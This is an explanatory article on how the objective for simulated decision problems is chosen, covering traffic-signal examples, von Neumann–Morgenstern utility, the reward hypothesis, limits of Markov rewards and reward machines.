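# Choosing the objective for decisions made in a simulation: what "optimal" is relative to

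## What must be fixed before an action can be called optimal

People often test decisions on a computer model before acting on them. Traffic engineers run candidate signal timings on a simulated road network, and robotics teams train controllers on a simulated arm. An algorithm searches through possible ways of acting and returns the one with the highest score, which its users call optimal.

The score comes from an *objective*, a complete rule for ranking ways of acting from better to worse. Decision theory, operations research, control theory, game theory, and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback) all study how to find the best action for a given objective. In each field, somebody must first supply the objective, along with several other things that are easier to overlook. Changing any one of these can change which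 action is best.

### The basic model

A *simulator* is a program that takes a state and an action and produces the next state, possibly at random. At a road junction, the *state* might include how many cars are waiting on each approach and which light is green. The *action* might be to keep the lights as they are or to switch them. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on what the controller has observed. Running the simulator under a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. If the simulator is random, the same policy can produce a different trajectory on each run.

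Ranking trajectories also requires a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step. For waiting lines, Van Roy (2025) proposes the negative of the queue length in the lecture notes *Objectives*, so each waiting customer subtracts one point per time step. If 2, 3 and then 1 cars are waiting in three successive seconds, the rewards are −2, −3 and −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, here −6, which means that the drivers waited a total of six car-seconds.

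A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The formalism came out of operations research in the 1950s.

Van Roy uses a slightly different definition, which includes only the states, the actions and the probabilities. The reward is chosen separately afterwards. In his example, the game Tetris, one natural reward counts the rows that a move eliminates. Another gives a very large negative number to a move that ends the game and zero to every other move. The board and the pieces are the same under both rewards, but two players who survive the first twenty moves tie on the second reward, even if one has cleared six rows and the other none.

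One more step separates a return from a ranking of policies. A return scores a finished trajectory, while the designer has to choose a policy before chance has done its work. The usual answer is to take the *expected return*, the average over all trajectories that the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the optimal policy as the one that maximises this quantity. With the simulator $M$ and the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies written in, the definition reads:

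$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In words: among the policies in $\Pi$, take one whose trajectories in $M$ have the highest expected sum of rewards.

### What optimality is relative to

Almost every symbol in that formula stands for a choice, and so "optimal" is a relation between a policy and all of these:

- The goal being scored ($r$): a policy may be best for clearing rows and only middling for staying alive.
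- The way scores add up over time (the sum): a designer may count all seconds equally, or shrink later rewards with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay.
- The way scores add up over chance (the expectation): two plans with the same average can differ in how often they go badly wrong, and a cautious designer may not want to treat them as equal.
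- The simulator ($M$): a policy that is best in one model of the traffic may lose in another.
- The information available (what the policy takes as its input): a rule that reacts to a detector in the side road is no use at a junction that lacks one.
- The set of policies compared ($\Pi$): the winner has beaten only the candidates that were in the race.

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a shorter list of what determines which action is rational: the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge of its environment, the actions available to it, and everything it has perceived so far. The difference is mostly in how the items are grouped. Their performance measure scores a whole sequence of states, so it already includes the adding-up over time. Their definition of a rational agent covers the adding-up over chance,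 because such an agent chooses the action with the highest expected score.

The chapter's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its program tells it to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Suppose it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. Russell and Norvig claim that no other program then has a higher expected score. If each move loses a point, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between two clean squares until time runs out. A better program stops when both are clean. But if clean squares can become dirty again, stopping for good is also a mistake. Whether a program is optimal therefore depends on both the goal and the world it runs in.

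Even when everything on the list is fixed, a best policy may not exist. Van Roy gives an example with one state, one decision, and actions numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on without end, where action $a$ earns $1 - 1/a$. Each action earns less than the next, so no policy is best. He considers such cases pathological and says they almost never come up in practice.

### One junction, three best plans

Which action is optimal depends on the goal, as a small invented example can show by hand. One morning, a junction serves 100 cars on the main road and 10 on a side road, and the engineers can choose from three signal plans.

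| Plan | Wait on main road (100 cars) | Wait on side road (10 cars) | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 120 s | 20.0 s | 120 s |
| B | 20 s | 40 s | 21.8 s | 40 s |
| C | 30 s | 30 s | 30.0 s | 30 s |

Plan A has the lowest mean wait, and plan C has the lowest maximum wait. Plan B has the lowest mean among the plans under which nobody waits more than 60 seconds, a limit that excludes A. Each plan is optimal under a different rule, so the engineers could know everything about the junction and still not know which plan to install until they choose a rule.

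The queue-length reward from the earlier arithmetic belongs with the first rule. Summed over the morning, it gives returns of −2,200 for A, −2,400 for B and −3,300 for C, so it ranks the plans in the same order as the mean wait does. An engineer who adopts it has in effect chosen plan A, perhaps without thinking about the ten drivers on the side road. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) points out that rewards based on queue length can minimise total waiting and still leave some vehicles with intolerably long waits, because they ignore how long each vehicle has already waited.

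One remedy is to square the delays, as *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (2021) does, so that many short delays count for less than a few long ones. Squaring each driver's whole wait at the invented junction gives totals of 154,000 for A, 56,000 for B and 99,000 for C. B comes first again, as it did under the 60-second rule, but this time because its total is the lowest. The two rules can disagree, since a plan with waits of 5 and 61 seconds would have a lower total than B but break the 60-second limit.

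The other items on the list can change the answer just as easily. For example, an error of three cars in the simulator's traffic count can change which plan is optimal. If the rule is still the mean wait and each plan's waits stay the same, but the side road has 13 cars instead of 10, the total wait is 2,560 car-seconds under plan A and 2,520 under plan B, so B has the lower mean wait.

The optimal policy also depends on what the controller can observe. Suppose that half of all mornings bring 10 side-road cars and half bring 30, and the aim is to minimize total waiting. Without a detector, the controller does best by running B every day, which averages 2,800 car-seconds. With a detector, it can run A on quiet mornings and B on busy ones, which averages 2,700, so running B every day is no longer optimal. The result also depends on which policies are compared. If B is removed from the original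 table, C ranks first under the 60-second rule.

Some comparisons hold under any reasonable goal. A fourth plan with waits of 35 and 125 seconds would be worse than A for every driver, so no rule that favours shorter waits could put it first. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a more realistic simulation, which compared five signal controllers on a model of five junctions in Esslingen am Neckar, Germany, with 20 runs for each. A controller with fixed timings came last on all four fairness measures and had an average delay of about 325 seconds, compared with 114 to 145 for the others.

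The choice of measure starts to matter at the top of their table, where one of the two controllers they propose has the lowest average delay, 114.28 seconds, and the other has the lowest maximum delay, 808.15 seconds against 852.30. This split is weak evidence, though, because the maxima vary from run to run with standard deviations of 184 and 268 seconds, and a gap of 44 could easily be chance. The team also tuned the controllers' parameters only for low average delay, and a controller tuned for low maximum delay might look quite different.

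### Objective, reward, utility, cost, metric, proxy

People often use "objective", "reward" and "cost" interchangeably, which causes some of the confusion about optimality. The *objective* is the whole ranking rule, such as "the lowest mean wait with no wait above 60 seconds". "Minus the queue length" is only a *reward*. It becomes part of an objective once someone decides how to combine it over time and across random outcomes. A *cost* is a reward with the sign reversed. Control theorists minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards. Murphy notes that control theorists also say "plant" and "controller" where reinforcement learning researchers say "environment" and "agent".

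A *utility function* gives a number to a whole outcome, while a reward belongs to a single step. Its defining job is to rank gambles: the better gamble is the one with the higher expected utility. (A theorem of decision theory states when preferences allow such a function.)

An *evaluation metric* is what people measure afterwards to judge a policy, whether or not the algorithm had access to it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. Whether a formula is a proxy depends on whose goal we are considering. Queue length directly measures what matters to a town that wants the least total waiting, but it is a proxy for a town that wants nobody stranded, and plan A suggests it is a poor one.

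In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li (2025) deliberately trained robot vehicles on a reward that differs from the evaluation metric. The vehicles learned to decide whether to stop or go at 18 simulated junctions modelled on Colorado Springs. The reward starts with a term for the wait in the vehicle's own queue, then subtracts 0.2 times the variance in queue length across eight approaches, 0.5 times a collision-threat score, and 1 whenever a safety mechanism overrides an unsafe move.

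Islam and Li judged the result by other quantities, including average wait, the share of "go" decisions that the safety mechanism overrode, and "maximum starvation", the longest unbroken period in which some approach has an average wait above 60 seconds. When robot vehicles made up 90% of the traffic, maximum starvation was 139.5 seconds, 63% less than under an earlier learned controller that had no fairness term.

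No term in the reward measures starvation. The variance penalty was meant to reduce it and, judging by the figures, it did. But the policy may not minimize starvation, because it is at best optimal for a weighted sum whose weights Islam and Li chose after preliminary experiments.

### The designer's objective and the algorithm's signal

So a person and the algorithm they use may rank outcomes differently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two reward functions. The function $r^*$ represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, and the agent optimises $\hat{r}$, which only approximates $r^*$. There are several reasons a designer might give the agent a different function from the one they care about.

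Designers cannot write down everything they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer tends to have particular training situations in mind and checks that the reward produces good behaviour in those. They propose treating the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in the context in which it was written.

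A second reason is that the real goal can be hard to learn from. According to *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019), the ultimate aim of signal control is to minimise the travel time of all vehicles, but travel time is hard to use as a reward, so researchers use queue length, waiting time or speed instead. One difficulty is that a car's total travel time is known only when the car has left the network, long after many of the signal changes that affected it.

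In an older line of work, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked the question in general form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis then treated the agent's reward as something the designer selects, and judged the selection by the designer's own goals. An agent with limited computing power may serve those goals better by pursuing a reward that differs from them. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call selecting the agent's reward in this way the optimal reward problem.

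*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control under Real-World Limitations* (2020) tested several rewards in a narrow simulated setting and judged every resulting controller by the average wait per vehicle. Rewards based on average speed did best at low, medium and high demand, and throughput was consistently the worst. Rewards based on waiting time itself gave inconsistent results across the demand levels, so training on waiting time was not the surest way to shorten waits in these simulations.

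Finally, the designer may have information that the algorithm lacks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which studies when maximising a sum of rewards can express a goal, allows for a designer who observes more than the agent does. The 2021 traffic controller with partial detection is an example. Its input covers only "connected" vehicles, which report their position, but its reward counts the delay of every vehicle. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, which already tracks every car.

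### Why optimisation cannot choose its own objective

Even a very good algorithm cannot find the right objective, because an optimiser takes a ranking as its input. To find the best of the three rules for the junction, it needs some way to score them. If the rules are scored by the mean wait of the plan that each one selects, the mean-wait rule wins, with 20.0 seconds. If they are scored by the longest wait, the worst-wait rule wins, with 30 seconds. In general, the policy that maximises an objective does at least as well on that objective as the policy that any other objective would select from the same set. Any objective therefore comes first, or ties for first, when it is also used to score the alternatives.

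Anyone who calls one objective better than another is therefore using a further standard. At the junction, that standard might be a legal limit on waiting time, or a view about what the town owes people who live on side roads.

The optimal reward problem still needs an objective supplied from outside, even though Sorg and his co-authors optimise over reward functions. Their outer search scores each reward function by how well it serves the designer's goals, and those goals are an input to the search.

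The economist Herbert Simon took the same view of all reasoning in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He called reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that it can help people reach a goal but cannot choose the goal for them (quoted in Boris Smus's notes on Simon). Some philosophers disagree, because they think reason can also criticise ultimate ends. The point about algorithms holds either way, because an optimiser has no ranking except the one it is given.

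Optimisation can show people what their objective implies, and this often changes their minds. An engineer who asked for the lowest mean wait may withdraw the request on seeing 120 seconds in the side-road column. In 2023, Knox and colleagues checked published reward functions for self-driving cars in this way. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reports that, under even the most risk-averse of those functions, a policy would be acceptable despite crashing 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Nothing in the reward function marks that rate as too high, so Knox and colleagues had to bring in the comparison with human drivers from outside.

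## When a goal can be written as a reward

A designer who knows what they want still has to express it in a form an algorithm can use. In reinforcement learning that form is nearly always a reward, one number per step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2004 *reward hypothesis*, which Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

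In that wording the hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute, because "goals and purposes" could mean almost anything. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three co-authors, gives the hypothesis an exact meaning. It defines a goal as a preference between gambles over *histories*, where a history is the finite record of what the agent has observed and done. If the agent observes the whole state, its history is the trajectory. One policy is at least as good as another if, for all runs beyond some length, the designer likes its gamble over histories at least as much. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order, possibly with discounting.

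Whether such a reward exists depends on the preferences. The argument goes first from preferences to a utility for each whole history, then from that utility to a reward for each step.

### Utility from choices between gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the first stage in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Suppose a courier robot can deliver a parcel on time (outcome A), deliver it a day late (B) or lose it (C). A gamble gives each outcome a probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles:

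- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing both X and Y with the same third gamble Z, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, there is some probability $p$ at which "X with probability $p$, otherwise Z" is exactly as good as Y.

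*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends independence with a coin that has already landed but is still covered. If it landed on the side that gives Z, the choice between X and Y makes no difference. If it landed on the other side, the person gets whichever they chose, so they should choose the one they prefer. Continuity is easier to doubt, because a client who would not accept even a tiny chance of a lost parcel in return for punctuality has no break-even probability.

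Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. For a gamble that gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$:

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

The usual proof builds the utility function from break-even probabilities, and a designer can do the same with a real client. The designer assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, A, and 0 to the worst, C, then asks the client what chance of getting A, and otherwise C, would be exactly as good as getting B for certain. If the client answers 70%, then $u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$.

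That one answer settles many other choices. A route with a 60% chance of delivering on time, a 30% chance of delivering late and a 10% chance of losing the parcel has an expected utility of $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.81$. This is higher than the 0.7 for a certain late delivery, so the client should prefer the route. If the chances are instead 50%, 20% and 30%, the expected utility is 0.64, and the client should prefer the certain late delivery.

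The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. With 60 for A and −40 for C, the same answer puts B at $0.7 \times 60 - 0.3 \times 40 = 30$, and every comparison between gambles stays the same. In general, one can replace $u$ by $a + bu$, with $b$ positive, much as one can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Calling A "twice as good" as B is therefore meaningless, because A's value is twice B's on the new scale but only 1.43 times B's on the old one. Relative gaps are meaningful, since B lies 70% of the way from C to A on both scales.

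### From whole histories to single steps

In a simulator the outcomes are whole histories, so the theorem gives each history a number. Turning these numbers into rewards is easy if the reward may depend on the past. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility which that step brings about:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the step $t$. Over a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The four axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis, in a sense that Bowling and colleagues call trivial. However, computing the reward requires remembering everything that has happened.

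The memory can be large even in a toy problem. A program that plans a week of meals, choosing fish or pasta for each lunch and dinner, makes 14 choices, so there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible menus. Each menu could need its own utility. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, needs four numbers: one each for fish at lunch, pasta at lunch, fish at dinner and pasta at dinner.

Four numbers cannot reproduce every ranking of 16,384 menus, so a Markov reward must assume something about the preferences. Bowling and colleagues state the assumption as a fifth axiom, *temporal indifference*. Write $t \cdot A$ for the step $t$ followed by the gamble A over what comes next. The axiom requires that each step $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

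$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". The formula looks odd because it mentions only gambles, so that one could test a person on it before assigning any utilities. In terms of utilities it is much simpler:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

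Putting a step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on the step and not on the futures, and it can never reverse their order. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, the axiom requires a person to be indifferent between two bets on a fair coin. One bet gives "the step, then A" on heads and B on tails, and the other gives "the step, then B" on heads and A on tails. The person must therefore not mind which future the extra step delays, even if A is far better than B.

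The reward now follows in a line or two. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and set its utility to 0. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the step $t$ on its own. Substituting a history $h$ for A gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

So the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, which is calculated the same way. For the earlier three seconds of queueing, with rewards of −2, −3 and −1, the utility is −6 when every $\gamma$ is 1. When every $\gamma$ is 0.9, it is $-2 + 0.9 \times (-3 + 0.9 \times (-1)) = -5.51$.

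Conversely, any ranking that comes from such a reward and discount satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues call the two-way result the Markov reward theorem. The discount is part of the preferences here, and it may differ from step to step. Their paper includes an algorithm that recovers the reward and discount functions from comparisons among single steps and steps taken twice in a row. For instance, if a step has utility 10 and taking it twice has utility 19, then $19 = 10 + \gamma \times 10$, so $\gamma$ is 0.9.

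The designer may still multiply all rewards by a positive number, but can no longer choose the zero point, because the empty history has utility 0. This matters when runs differ in length. If every step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, a two-step run returns −2 and ranks above a four-step run, which returns −4. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the returns to 2 and 4, so the four-step run ranks higher.

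Others had reached related results from slightly different axioms. In 2019 Silviu Pitis derived a discount that depends on the state and action from the four axioms and three more of his own, and argued that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add only one axiom to the four, *memorylessness*. Under it, which of two futures from a given state is better does not depend on what happened before that state.

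Their proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which implies that two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in zero point and scale. If preferences are memoryless, a person ranks the futures that follow a step $t$ exactly as they would have without it, so $u(t \cdot h)$ and $u(h)$ are two such functions over $h$. The shift in zero point is the reward $r(t)$, and the change of scale is a multiplier $m(t)$. The formula is the same as before except that $m(t)$ can be any positive number, including one above 1, which makes later rewards count for more.

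Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get the plain undiscounted sum of rewards. Additivity forces every multiplier to equal 1. An even stronger axiom covers goals for which only the result matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Under that axiom, utility is a number attached to the final state minus a number attached to the starting state.

### Two goals that no Markov reward expresses

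In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues supposed that a designer has a list of acceptable policies for a known simulator, and asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. They considered deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For some lists, no such reward exists. One of their examples is the list of policies that always move a robot on a grid in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

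Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the goal is to take a different action in each state. The meal planner matches this example if the designer wants variety and does not care which dish comes first. FP stands for the policy "fish at lunch, pasta at dinner", and PF, FF and PP are named the same way. The designer wants FP and PF to be optimal, and FF and PP to be worse.

Dinner follows lunch whatever the planner serves, so the transitions ignore the action. Let $L$ and $D$ be the expected numbers of lunches and dinners in a run, discounted if necessary. They are the same for every policy, and the value of a policy that serves $x$ at lunch and $y$ at dinner is

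$$V(x, y) = L\, r(\text{lunch}, x) + D\, r(\text{dinner}, y)$$

Adding the values of the two wanted policies counts each of the four rewards once. So does adding the values of the two unwanted ones, and therefore

$$V(F,P) + V(P,F) = V(F,F) + V(P,P)$$

If both wanted policies beat both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. For example, if the rewards are 3 for fish and 1 for pasta at lunch, and 2 for fish and 4 for pasta at dinner, then over one lunch and one dinner FP scores 7, PF scores 3, and FF and PP each score 5. Raising PF to the level of FP would only bring FF and PP up to the same level.

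Bowling and colleagues point out that the example breaks the temporal indifference axiom. Pasta is the better dinner after a fish lunch, but fish is better after a pasta lunch. The first step therefore reverses the ranking of the two futures, which the axiom forbids.

The other counterexample involves states that the agent never reaches. A warehouse robot should keep out of the loading bay, and should stop if it ever finds itself there. A second robot also keeps out of the bay but would drive on if it were inside. Both robots do exactly the same things in the simulator, so they earn the same return under every possible reward, and no reward can rank one above the other.

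Bowling and colleagues reply that their assumptions rule out this preference before the axioms apply. They assume that designers rank policies by the histories the policies produce, and these two policies produce identical histories. That seems mathematically right, but the designer's wish is still reasonable, because the real warehouse may differ from the simulated one and somebody may push the robot into the bay. The designer can account for this possibility by starting a few simulated runs inside the bay. The two policies then produce different histories, and a reward for stopping can distinguish them.

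Abel and colleagues measured how often a goal has a matching reward by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, mostly in simulated worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. It rose when the researchers required only that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one, without requiring the acceptable ones to tie. Few people want a random set of policies, however, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a real project would have a goal that no reward matches.

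Their test of whether a reward can express a single goal is more useful. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the expected number of times it takes that action in that state multiplied by the reward for doing so. Once the expected counts are known, the value is linear in the rewards. A computer can therefore solve for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and place it as far as possible above the value of any unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. If the largest possible margin is zero, no reward expresses the goal. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

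The test needs the simulator's exact probabilities, and its result holds only for that simulator. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two simulators even when no single reward works in both.

### Adding memory, and what it costs

We can easily repair the failed meal planner by splitting the state "dinner" into "dinner after fish" and "dinner after pasta", and giving a reward of 1 for serving the dish that wasn't served at lunch. The reward again depends only on the current step, because the state now records what was served at lunch. Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that their test can be used to find out when a description of the state leaves out something the task requires.

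Storing past choices in the state makes the state space larger. Storing the last 14 choices between two dishes creates up to 16,384 versions of every state, and a learning algorithm has to learn what to do in each one. Most of that memory is unnecessary if the goal depends only on, say, whether fish has been served this week.

A *reward machine* stores only what matters to the goal. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a machine with a finite number of internal states that runs alongside the simulator. At each step it reads a list of simple facts, such as "the agent has just picked up wood". It then moves to a new internal state and selects the Markov reward function for that step.

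In one of their tasks, set in a small world inspired by the game Minecraft, the agent must collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory to make a bridge. A machine for this task needs five internal states, for "nothing yet", "wood only", "iron only", "both" and "done". If the agent picks up iron and goes straight to the factory, the machine stays in "iron only" and gives no reward. If the agent then fetches wood and returns to the factory, the machine moves through "both" to "done" and gives a reward of 1. The combined state space is at most five times the size of the original, however long the agent takes.

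Somebody still has to write the program that detects the facts, which can be hard when the simulator's state is an image. A reward machine also has finite memory, so it can check that the agent made three deliveries, but not that it made exactly as many deliveries as pick-ups when there is no limit on the number.

Writing the machine by hand is tedious for longer tasks, and Camacho and colleagues recommend writing the goal in a formal language and translating it automatically. *Linear temporal logic* is one such language. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, including $\Box$ for "always" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually". The instruction to avoid zombies becomes $\Box\,\neg\,\text{near zombie}$, and the bridge task becomes

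$$\Diamond(\text{wood} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory}) \;\wedge\; \Diamond(\text{iron} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory})$$

For formulas that can be translated into machines of this type, the number of internal states can, in the worst case, grow double-exponentially with the formula's length $n$. The growth is roughly $2^{2^n}$, which is about 4.3 billion at $n = 5$. However, Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice.

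A richer language does not simply add goals to those that a Markov reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing an objective, pair by pair, by which rankings of policies each can produce, and finds limits on all of them. The table gives an example of a limit for five of them.

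| Way of writing the objective | A ranking it cannot always produce |
|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Taking different actions in two states is best |
| Reward machine with discounting | Never making a certain mistake is best, and every other policy ties |
| Linear temporal logic | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a simulator without chance |
| Long-run average reward | A preference about the early steps only |
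| Expected utility of whole trajectories | A 50% chance of success is enough, and more earns no credit |

Without chance, a temporal logic formula cannot put three policies in strict order. Each policy produces one trajectory, and the formula is either true or false of it, so at least two of the three policies must share a truth value.

Reward machines with discounted rewards cannot express some goals, because a tiny change in the policy changes the discounted reward only slightly. Suppose an agent strays near a zombie with probability $p$ at every step, forever. If $p$ is zero, the agent is certain to satisfy "always avoid zombies", so its policy scores 1. If $p$ is above zero, however small, the agent will eventually break the rule, so every such policy scores 0. A discounted reward cannot reproduce this jump.

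The most expressive of the 17 languages can produce every ranking that the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. They mostly don't examine the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation, and they advise choosing a language to suit the task. They also assume a constant discount factor and policies that look only at the current state. Some of the limits may change if those assumptions do.

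### Whether a goal has to obey the axioms

A goal that no Markov reward can express must violate one of the axioms or the assumptions behind them. This could mean that the goal is flawed or that the axiom is too strict, and Subramani and colleagues leave open which is true. The answer seems to depend on the axiom.

Temporal indifference is a poor test of whether a goal is reasonable. Wanting a varied menu is reasonable, and the planner's preferences satisfied the axiom once its state recorded what it had served for lunch. Whether the axiom holds therefore depends on how the designer describes a step as well as on what they want. A penalty on the variance of returns also violates the axiom in one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, and it too can be expressed as a reward if the state includes more memory.

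The four older axioms are supposed to hold for any rational preference, so an objection to one of them is more serious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness. Writing down a Markov reward implies a comparison between every pair of outcomes, but some pairs may have no common measure. The paper draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick cannot simply be "greater" than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice might also be comparable only in particular respects, as might a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

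Completeness lets a person find two options equally good, but it rules out being unable to compare them. If someone found the walk and the breakfast equally good, better coffee would make them prefer the breakfast. Someone who still cannot choose after the coffee improves did not find the two equally good.

A more familiar objection is that people's choices systematically violate the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, among others, found. Bowling and colleagues answer that stating a goal is different from acting in pursuit of it, and their theorem is about the goal. For example, a person may have a consistent wish to save money and still buy lunch out every day.

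This is a good answer to the psychologists' findings, but it helps less with incomparability. A designer who cannot weigh safety against speed has no complete ranking to fall short of, but a reward will impose one. If the reward subtracts 1,000 for a collision and 1 for each minute of delay, one collision counts the same as 1,000 minutes of delay, whether or not anyone thinks it should.

The designer could also leave the ranking incomplete, as Robert Aumann's 1962 utility theory without the completeness axiom allows. The algorithm could then discard any policy that is worse than another on every standard the designer accepts, but it would often return several policies for a person to choose between. This is less convenient than a single optimum, but it may reflect the designer's views more accurately.

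Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan note that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals, and Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on an average can violate it.

### Rewards that contain the answer

On one reading of "goal", the reward hypothesis is plainly true. Suppose the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy $\pi^*$ that looks only at the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a reward that makes it optimal: $+1$ whenever the agent takes the action that $\pi^*$ prescribes, and $-1$ whenever it does anything else. The construction works for any such policy, including a foolish one. (It does not rescue the meal planner, whose designer wanted two different policies to be optimal and the other two not to be.)

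A reward of this kind encodes a solution. To write it, the designer must already know what to do in every state, so the algorithm only has to work out how to copy that solution. Bowling and colleagues make a similar complaint about defining goals by behaviour in general. They suggest that intelligence surely involves more computation than carrying out an already specified policy.

A reward of +1 for each action that matches $\pi^*$ and −1 for each that doesn't also ranks mistakes badly. Over ten steps without discounting, a policy that departs from $\pi^*$ on $k$ of them returns $10 - 2k$. A courier robot that throws the parcel into a river but otherwise follows $\pi^*$ scores 8, while one that wastes two steps waiting at a door and then delivers the parcel scores 6. Abel, Dabney and colleagues make the same point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task specifies only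 the best policy, it doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from staying at the start forever, because both are simply "not optimal".

Abel and colleagues tested such a reward on that grid, where the robot sometimes slips sideways. They chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones, computed a reward from them, and trained an agent on it with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from experience how good each action is in each state. The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the ordinary reward, $+1$ for the goal and $-1$ for the fire, agents learned more slowly, and at the end their policies still differed slightly, on average, from the acceptable ones. They acknowledge that the computed reward had a great deal of knowledge about the answer built into it.

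That knowledge may be useless once the simulator changes. If a road on the courier's route closes, the robot still gets the reward built from $\pi^*$ for driving up to the barrier. A reward for delivered parcels gives it nothing there, and an algorithm that optimises that reward in the updated simulator will search for a detour.

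## How outcomes are added up over time and over chance

Rewarding the courier robot for delivered parcels produces one number per step. Those numbers differ depending on whether a road closes during the run. To rank policies, the designer needs one rule for combining the numbers within a run and another for combining results across possible runs.

### Adding up over time

Researchers call the rule for time an *optimality criterion*. The simplest one is the expected return over a fixed number of steps $T$, the *horizon*. For a policy $\pi$ and a given starting state, this finite-horizon total is

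$$V_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

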